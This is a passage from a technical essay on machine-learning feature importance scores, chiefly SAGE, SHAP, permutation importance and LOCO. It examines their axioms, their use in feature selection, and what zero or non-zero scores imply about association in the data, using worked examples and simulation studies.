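
One-alone scores were within 0.03 of SAGE on every dataset and ahead of it on breast cancer. These gaps are too small to mean much, especially for credit quality and breast cancer, whose test sets had only 100 and 111 examples.

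The test is also easier to pass than it looks. Covert and colleagues first drew the size of each coalition, with all sizes equally likely, and then drew its members. Larger coalitions usually predict better and also have larger sums of scores, so any set of mostly positive scores will correlate with performance. Suppose 20 features are independent, ten are useless and the other ten are equally useful. A method that gives all 20 the same score still achieves a correlation of 0.96. The correlations for the digits are probably low because a few hundred pixels are enough to recognise a digit, so performance levels off while the sum of the scores keeps growing.

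A second experiment removes the effect of size. Covert and colleagues ranked the pixels of the digit images by each method, then retrained networks on equal numbers of the highest-ranked pixels and, separately, of the lowest-ranked pixels. A good ranking gives high accuracy in the first test and low accuracy in the second. SAGE was the best method at finding important pixels, and one-alone scores were the best at finding unimportant ones. SAGE also did well at the second task, while most of the other methods failed to find pixels without predictive power. One-alone scores plausibly succeeded on these images because pixels near the border are nearly always blank, and therefore useless both alone and in combination. That success would not carry over to data with strong interactions.

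These curves are better evidence for using SAGE in feature selection than the correlations are, but they come from one dataset. Covert and colleagues also calculated the scores on the same test data they used to measure performance, which can favour any method that uses the outcomes. Neither experiment included the usual ranking by mean absolute SHAP, so neither shows that SAGE selects features better than that ranking does.

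The conference reviewers of Covert and colleagues' paper disagreed about the experiments. One called SAGE a solid new tool for feature selection but asked for simulated data in which the true importance is known. Another complained about missing error bars and thought SAGE did not perform significantly better than permutation tests and SHAP. The harshest reviewer called the datasets trivial and the results insignificant, and wanted boosted trees and data from machine learning competitions. The published paper does use boosted trees for the bank, bike and credit data. The objection about permutation tests still applies because the two columns of the table are so close.

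### Why a fair division can select the wrong features

In *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021), Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen use toy games to show that the axioms that make the Shapley value a fair way to divide a payoff can work against the goals of feature selection.

In one game of this kind, three people who live along the same road share a taxi. The fares to their homes are 3, 7 and 10 euros, so a group's fare is the fare to its farthest home. All three split the first 3 euros equally, the two who travel farther split the next 4, and the last passenger pays the remaining 3 alone. The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6.

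Suppose a model predicts an outcome from four blood tests. The third test explains 10 units of the outcome's variance. The second is a blurred version of the third and explains 7, and the first is a blurred version of the second and explains 3. The fourth is unrelated to the others and adds 2 units to any coalition. The tests' scores, which are their Shapley values, are 1, 3, 6 and 2. A hospital that can afford two tests and picks the two with the highest scores gets the third and the second, which together explain 10 units. The third and the fourth would explain all 12. The second test ranks above the fourth even though it adds nothing once the third is included, and this happens with exact scores and the best possible model.

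The second test gets its 3 units from coalitions that lack the third test, and a hospital that has the third test will never use those coalitions. Verdinelli and Wasserman raise the same objection in general terms, seeing no clear reason why axioms for feature importance should refer to all submodels. The individual axioms are also poorly suited to feature selection. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to 12, however few tests are needed to reach that total. Symmetry gives exact copies the same score, but selection has to keep one and drop the other. The dummy property guarantees a score of zero only to features that are useless in every coalition.

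### The minimal axiom

Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose a different requirement, which they call the minimal axiom. A feature should have zero importance if and only if it is independent of the outcome given all the other features:

$$\phi_i = 0 \iff X_i \perp Y \mid X_{-i}.$$

SAGE can give credit to a feature that adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known. One study simulated two normal features with a correlation of 0.6 and an outcome proportional to the first, trained boosted trees on 10,000 samples, and repeated this 100 times. The second feature was redundant given the first, but it still received clearly positive SAGE values. The exact conditional values are 82% of the total for the first feature and 18% for the second. According to the study, such credit leads to false discoveries when scientists use the scores to decide which variables matter.

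Two irrelevant features that are correlated only with each other both get a SAGE value of 0, since adding either one to any coalition of features doesn't improve the predictions. Their paper therefore goes too far in stating that a feature gets 0 only if it is independent of the outcome and of all other features.

The minimal axiom also has a problem with redundant features. If two features are exact copies, each is independent of the outcome given the other, so both must get 0, and an analyst who deletes both loses all the information they carry. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, and suggest removing duplicates first. Near-copies satisfy the assumption, but their scores can still be arbitrarily close to 0. An analyst can therefore use a measure that obeys the axiom to identify a single feature to discard, but not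 a group of features to discard together.

### Is sharing credit a fault?

Defenders of SAGE can reply that the score is meant to share credit among redundant features. Covert and colleagues criticise leave-one-out scores for giving exact copies no credit, which is absurd if the goal is to learn where a model's accuracy comes from.

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues distinguish feature attribution from feature selection by their outputs. An attribution method returns an allocation, which assigns a number to each feature, while a selection method returns a single best coalition of features. Selection methods have a version of symmetry: if the best coalition contains one of two interchangeable features, swapping it for the other gives an equally good coalition. But they have no counterpart to efficiency, and their properties do not single out one method in the way the Shapley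 axioms do.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues concede part of this. In their example of house prices, the number of rooms and the floor area overlap. Discounting both makes sense for measuring unique contributions, but not for identifying useful predictors. The reply therefore successfully defends SAGE as an attribution, but it does not justify deleting the lowest-scoring features.

### Selection methods compared

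Zheng and Raskutti turned their smallest-contribution rule into a selection method, MinShap, which keeps a feature only if its smallest contribution exceeds a threshold based on sampling error. They compared MinShap with LOCO, the lasso and a test of conditional independence on four kinds of simulated outcome, using 20 features and 3,000 rows and repeating each simulation 100 times. MinShap had the highest accuracy overall, and LOCO kept too many irrelevant features.

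MinShap's selections were also more consistent than LOCO's. Across simulations, their average Jaccard similarity was between 0.78 and 0.98, compared with 0.67 to 0.74 for LOCO. Most of that advantage disappeared when Zheng and Raskutti ran LOCO on many random halves of the data and kept the features it selected at least 80% of the time. LOCO's similarity then rose to between 0.72 and 1.00, but it took much longer to run. MinShap needs a lot of computation too, since 50 orders of 20 features require about 1,000 trained models. It would also discard features that matter only in combination, such as the XOR pair.

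Comparisons that include SHAP often find little difference between importance measures. *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression* (2026) studies an algorithm that evolves new features and protects the important ones from being lost. It compares three measures of importance: SHAP values, the model's coefficients, and the fall in $R^2$ after refitting without the feature. SHAP and the coefficients tied in the vast majority of comparisons, which is unsurprising because in a linear model a feature's mean absolute SHAP is its absolute coefficient times its average distance from the mean. Refitting gave mixed results and did worse with correlated features, because each scored low when the other could compensate for its removal.

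*Strategic inputs* (2025) compares permutation importance with ShapG, another score based on the Shapley value, on ten datasets. In classification, models retrained on the top 80% of features by either score lost less than 4% of their accuracy on average. For regression, permutation importance was more reliable. But keeping 80% of the features is a mild test, which many rankings would pass if the data contain some redundancy. Removing features also made some models slower to train.

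Neither study compares mean absolute SHAP with SAGE, but overfitting is one case where the two should select different features. Suppose a model gives an irrelevant feature a coefficient of 0.5 and a relevant one its correct coefficient of 0.3, and both features are independent and standard normal. Mean absolute SHAP is 0.40 for the irrelevant feature and 0.24 for the relevant one, so an analyst who deletes the lower-scoring feature removes the wrong one. SAGE ranks them correctly on new data, with values of −0.25 and 0.09. Evaluating the retrained model then requires a third dataset that was not used for training or for computing the scores.

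## What do the scores say about the data rather than the model?

Scientists often train a model to learn about the process that produced the data. A doctor may want to predict a disease accurately from several biomarkers and also learn which of them are related to it. The true relationship is unknown, so the doctor studies the model instead and treats its importance scores as facts about the disease. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, work out when this is justified.

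One example is a random forest that predicts daily bike rentals from 12 features, such as weather and season, and explains 90% of the variance on new data. Permutation importance and LOCO both rank temperature and season among its six most important features, but the order differs. Neither ranking is wrong, because the two scores measure different things.

### Three questions about association

A feature is associated with the outcome if knowing the feature changes the distribution of the outcome. The doctor could ask about three kinds of association:

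- **Alone:** does the biomarker say anything about the disease by itself?
- **Given all other features:** does it add anything once every other measurement is known?
- **Given a chosen set:** does it add anything to the tests that the hospital already performs?

The answers can differ. In the XOR game, neither feature on its own is associated with the outcome, but each is associated with it given the other. If $Y = X_1$ and $X_2$ is a slightly noisy copy of $X_1$, then $X_2$ on its own is associated with $Y$, but not once $X_1$ is known. Ewald and colleagues conclude that no single score can answer more than one of the questions.

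### What zero and non-zero scores imply

The table gives their main rules. "Best" means that the model makes the best possible predictions for its loss, either squared error or cross-entropy.

| Score | If it is not 0, the feature is associated with the outcome | If it is 0, there is no such association |
|---|---|---|
| One alone | alone, if the model is best | if the model is best for cross-entropy |
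| Permutation importance | alone, if the feature is independent of the others given the outcome | if the feature is also independent of the others overall and the model is best for cross-entropy |
| Conditional permutation | given all other features, for any model | if the model is best for cross-entropy |
| LOCO | given all other features, if both models are best | if both models are best for cross-entropy |
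| Conditional SAGE | given at least one coalition, if the model is best | if the model is best for cross-entropy |
| Marginal SAGE | no rule | no rule |

Conditional permutation has the least restrictive rule, because it holds for any model, good or bad. If a feature adds no information about the outcome beyond the other features, a replacement drawn from its distribution given those features has the same relationship with them and with the outcome. Using the replacement therefore can't change the model's risk.

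Ordinary permutation also breaks the feature's link with the other features, and this alone can raise the risk. Suppose $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, both are unrelated to $Y$, and the model is $x_1 - x_2$. All three variables have variance 1. The model always predicts 0, which is the best possible prediction, and its risk is 1. Shuffling $X_1$ raises the risk to 3, so an unrelated feature gets a score of 2. Such results can also occur when the features are independent, as in the XOR game, where shuffling either feature ruins the predictions.

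The rules for zero scores require cross-entropy because the best prediction under squared error depends only on the average outcome. If rents have the same average in two districts but vary more in one, the district is associated with the rent but doesn't change that prediction. A model that ignores the district is therefore still optimal, and every score is 0.

These rules apply to exact scores, and most of them assume the best possible model, which nobody can be sure of having. A confidence interval can't replace these assumptions. In an example from *xplainfi*, $Y = 2X_1 + X_3 + \text{noise}$, and $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $X_1$ but adds no information about $Y$ once $X_1$ is known. For boosted trees, shuffling $X_2$ still lowered $R^2$ by 0.0011, with a 95% interval from 0.0005 to 0.0017. The interval excludes zero because the trees evidently use $X_2$ a little.

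### Which coalition does conditional SAGE refer to?

A non-zero conditional SAGE value shows only that the feature is associated with the outcome given some coalition of other features, possibly the empty one. It does not identify the coalition.

The earlier example from Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, where $Y = ZW + \text{noise}$ and a proxy $Q$ has a correlation of 0.6 with $Z$, shows how little this can mean.

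| Score | $Z$ | $W$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave one out | 0.64 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional SAGE | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

All of $Q$'s credit comes from the coalition $\{W\}$. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen stress that this is not an error, because the Shapley value is meant to divide credit for information among the features that carry it. $Q$ could be useful to a researcher who has measured $W$ but not $Z$. It would be wrong to conclude from the 0.06 that $Q$ adds something to $Z$ and $W$ together.

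Ewald and colleagues recommend using the difference $v_f(G \cup \{i\}) - v_f(G)$, with conditional removal, to measure what feature $i$ adds to a chosen set $G$. For $Q$, this difference is 0.36 if $G = \{W\}$ and 0 if $G = \{Z, W\}$. SAGE averages such differences across sets, so its score does not show the difference for a particular $G$.

With squared error or cross-entropy loss, a positive conditional SAGE value implies that the feature is associated with the outcome given at least one coalition, even if the model is poor. To see why, suppose feature $i$ is not associated with the outcome given any coalition $S$. The restricted prediction $f_S$ is the average of $f_{S \cup \{i\}}$ over values of $X_i$ that, given $X_S$, are unrelated to the outcome. The loss of an average prediction is never larger than the average loss, so adding feature $i$ to $S$ can't reduce the risk, and the SAGE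 value can't be positive. A negative value doesn't require an association, since an irrelevant feature with a fitted coefficient of 0.5 scores −0.25.

### Suppressor variables and marginal SAGE

Ewald and colleagues found no clear rule for marginal SAGE. Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose that, for the best possible model, a feature's marginal SAGE value is 0 exactly when the feature is not associated with the outcome given all other features (their minimal axiom). Their proof shows only that a feature gets 0 if the best model does not depend on it. The converse is false, because a feature the best model depends on can also get 0.

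A suppressor variable improves predictions without being associated with the outcome on its own. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model needs the patient's age to determine whether a reading is unusual.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) studies a simple case in which one feature is the outcome plus a disturbance and the other is the disturbance alone. The paper uses two classes, but the arithmetic is easier with normal variables. Let $Y$ and $N$ be independent standard normal variables, and let $X_1 = Y + N$ and $X_2 = N$. The model $x_1 - x_2$ then predicts $Y$ perfectly.

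| Score | $X_1$ | $X_2$ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| One alone | 0.5 | 0 |
| Leave one out | 1 | 0.5 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| Conditional SAGE | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Marginal SAGE | 1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, marginal | 1.13 | 0.80 |

Under marginal removal, the model given only $X_2$ predicts $-x_2$, which raises the risk from 1 to 2. Adding $X_2$ to $X_1$ lowers the risk from 1 to 0. These two contributions cancel, so the marginal SAGE value of $X_2$ is 0, even though losing $X_2$ would raise the lowest achievable risk from 0 to 0.5.

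Even the half that Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove, that a non-zero value shows an association given all other features, holds only if the model also ignores redundant features on impossible inputs. In the four-point example from the previous section, marginal SAGE gives a value of 1 to a feature that the best possible model needs only on inputs that never occur.

Haufe and colleagues think that an importance method should give credit only to features that are associated with the outcome on their own. Permutation importance, LIME and SHAP all fail this test. This criticism is right for a scientist who would read a high score for age as a link between age and the disease. But for a doctor deciding what to measure, age deserves its credit because the predictions get worse without it.

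### Why averaged SHAP values support no such inference

Ewald and colleagues leave mean absolute SHAP out of their rules because its definition does not involve the outcome, so it can't be evidence that a feature is associated with the outcome. If the model uses an irrelevant feature, explaining more cases only makes that feature's positive score more precise.

If the model is the best possible one, a non-zero SHAP value under conditional removal implies that the feature is associated with the target given some coalition of other features, as a non-zero SAGE value would. This inference depends entirely on the assumption about the model, which mean absolute SHAP can't test. SAGE values on new data provide a partial check, since a clearly negative conditional value is impossible for the best model.

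### A simulation with cancelling terms

Ewald and colleagues tested their rules on simulated data with five features. $X_1$, $X_3$ and $X_5$ are independent and standard normal. $X_2$ is a nearly exact copy of $X_1$, with added noise that has a standard deviation of 0.001. $X_4$ is a looser copy of $X_3$, with noise of 0.1. The outcome is

$$Y = X_4 + X_5 + X_4X_5 + \text{noise}.$$

For the best possible model and squared error, the exact scores are:

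| Score | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ | $X_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alone | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Leave one out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 2.01 |
| Conditional SAGE | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 1.67 |

Ewald and colleagues say that only $X_5$ is associated with $Y$ given all other features. Strictly, $X_4$ is too, because its own noise affects the outcome and $X_3$ doesn't contain that noise. Its effect is only about 1% of that of $X_5$, so it would be hard to see in a chart.

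A linear regression with all pairwise interactions and a random forest, both trained on 7,000 rows, each explained more than 99% of the variance on new data. Conditional SAGE correctly picked out $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$. LOCO and conditional permutation picked out $X_5$.

Methods that break the link between features went wrong on the regression, which contained the terms

$$0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2.$$

These terms cancel almost perfectly on real data, so they don't harm the predictions. Such terms commonly arise from estimation error. When two features differ by only 0.001, the data barely constrain their individual coefficients, and with 7,000 rows the standard error of each is about 1.2.

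Shuffling $X_1$ stops the terms from cancelling and raises the risk by about 0.26. Permutation importance therefore marked $X_1$ and $X_2$ as relevant, though neither has anything to do with $Y$. It also failed to identify $X_3$, presumably because the models relied on $X_4$ instead. Predictive power under marginal removal had a similar problem. With $X_1$ alone, the $0.36x_1$ in the prediction is not cancelled, so the two terms give $X_1$ a score of −0.13. Ewald and colleagues found negative scores for both $X_1$ and $X_2$.

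Marginal SAGE gave negative values to most features of the regression, a result that Ewald and colleagues call inconclusive. The two cancelling terms can't explain it by themselves, because each feature loses 0.13 if it joins before the other and gains 0.13 if it joins after, which averages to 0. The negative values may come from similar pairs among the interaction terms, or from estimation error. For the random forest, marginal SAGE gave results similar to those of conditional SAGE.

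Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that permutation importance is more reliable than this suggests. They argue that a model trained on enough data learns to ignore features that add nothing to the others, and that permutation importance then detects association given all other features. But this can take a lot of data, since the regression would need about 8 million rows to bring the standard error down to 0.036, a tenth of the coefficient in the simulation.

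Reyero Lobo and colleagues also reanalysed the bike data with boosted trees. The year got a permutation importance of 0, while conditional SAGE assigned it some importance. The data described by Ewald and colleagues include the number of days since the start of the records, which determines the year, so the year adds no information to the other features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues take the result as evidence against the warning that permutation importance can credit unrelated features. However, the warning is only that this can happen, so one dataset where it doesn't can't refute it.

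### How well do trained models recover the true scores?

The inference rules give the conditions under which a score is 0, but a scientist may also care about the order and size of the scores. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (November 2026) distinguish four estimands and pair each with an estimator.

| Estimand | What it measures | Estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Whether the best prediction function needs the feature | The top features by any of the scores below |
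| Marginal | The fall in risk from the feature alone | A model trained on that feature |
| Conditional | The fall in risk when the feature joins all the others | LOCO |
| Shapley | The average fall in risk over all coalitions | Conditional SAGE |

Here "marginal" and "conditional" refer to the other features already present, not to the way of removing features.

The study compared two tabular foundation models (TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2), three kinds of boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and the elastic net. The simulated data had 200 or 1,000 training rows, 10 or 50 normally distributed features, and correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within certain pairs. Some features drove the outcome, some shared that role with a partner, some were only proxies and most were irrelevant. With four kinds of outcome, this made 48 scenarios, each repeated 50 times. SAGE required too much computation for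 50 features, so the study included it only for 10.

The scores were judged on support, rank and magnitude. Support is the F1 score for finding the features whose true score is above 0. Rank is the correlation between the estimated and true order of the relevant features. Magnitude is the typical error in each feature's share of the total, so lower is better. The table gives averages for the nonlinear outcome, which is a sum of separate curves such as squares and sines.

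| Estimand and criterion | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal: support | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.77–0.85 | 0.55 |
| Marginal: rank | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81–0.87 | −0.03 |
| Marginal: magnitude error | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.053–0.098 | 0.139 |
| Conditional: support | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.52 |
| Conditional: rank | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.21 |
| Conditional: magnitude error | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.027–0.031 | 0.163 |
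| Shapley: support | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.49 |
| Shapley: rank | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79–0.82 | −0.04 |
| Shapley: magnitude error | 0.055 | 0.056 | 0.057–0.061 | 0.207 |

The elastic net's results show how much the rules depend on a good model. Its scores were about as accurate as the other models' when the outcome was linear, but when the outcome was nonlinear, its feature rankings were close to random for two of the three estimands.

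The foundation models led most clearly on marginal importance, but part of that lead may come from how the researchers trained the boosted trees. They tuned each kind of tree model on all features and reused the settings for models with a single feature, which encourages overfitting. The problem was most visible when the outcome consisted only of interactions, so that every true marginal score was 0. The absolute scores should then have summed to 0, but they summed to between 1.7 and 6.5 times the variance of the outcome for the boosted trees, compared with 0.07 times for TabPFN-3.

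The foundation models did not always score highest. With 1,000 rows, 50 features, correlations of 0.9 and an outcome made only of interactions, their support scores for conditional importance were 0.67 and 0.57, while the boosted trees averaged 0.75.

The SAGE results are harder to compare with the rest. The magnitude errors are larger partly because there are fewer features, so each has a larger share of the total. Only four features enter the rank correlation, and two of them have identical true scores, so the correlation can't exceed about 0.95. The conditions also favour SAGE because Yasenov and Adams-Cohen removed features using the true conditional distributions, which a scientist with real data would have to estimate.

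### Association is not causation

Even an exact score from the best possible model wouldn't show that changing a feature changes the outcome. The scores depend only on the model and the joint distribution of the data, and different causal relationships can produce the same distribution.

Suppose that body temperature and the severity of an infection, both scaled to variance 1, have a correlation of 0.8. If the best linear model predicts severity from temperature alone, the SAGE value of temperature is 0.64. The value would be the same whether the infection raises the temperature or a high temperature worsens the infection. A drug that lowers the temperature by one unit would do nothing for the infection in the first case and reduce its severity by 0.8 units in the second.

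Marginal removal doesn't solve this problem, because the intervention Janzing and colleagues describe changes the model's inputs, not the patient's temperature. Ewald and colleagues note that learning what a treatment would do requires an experiment, or knowledge of the causes together with methods designed to use that knowledge.
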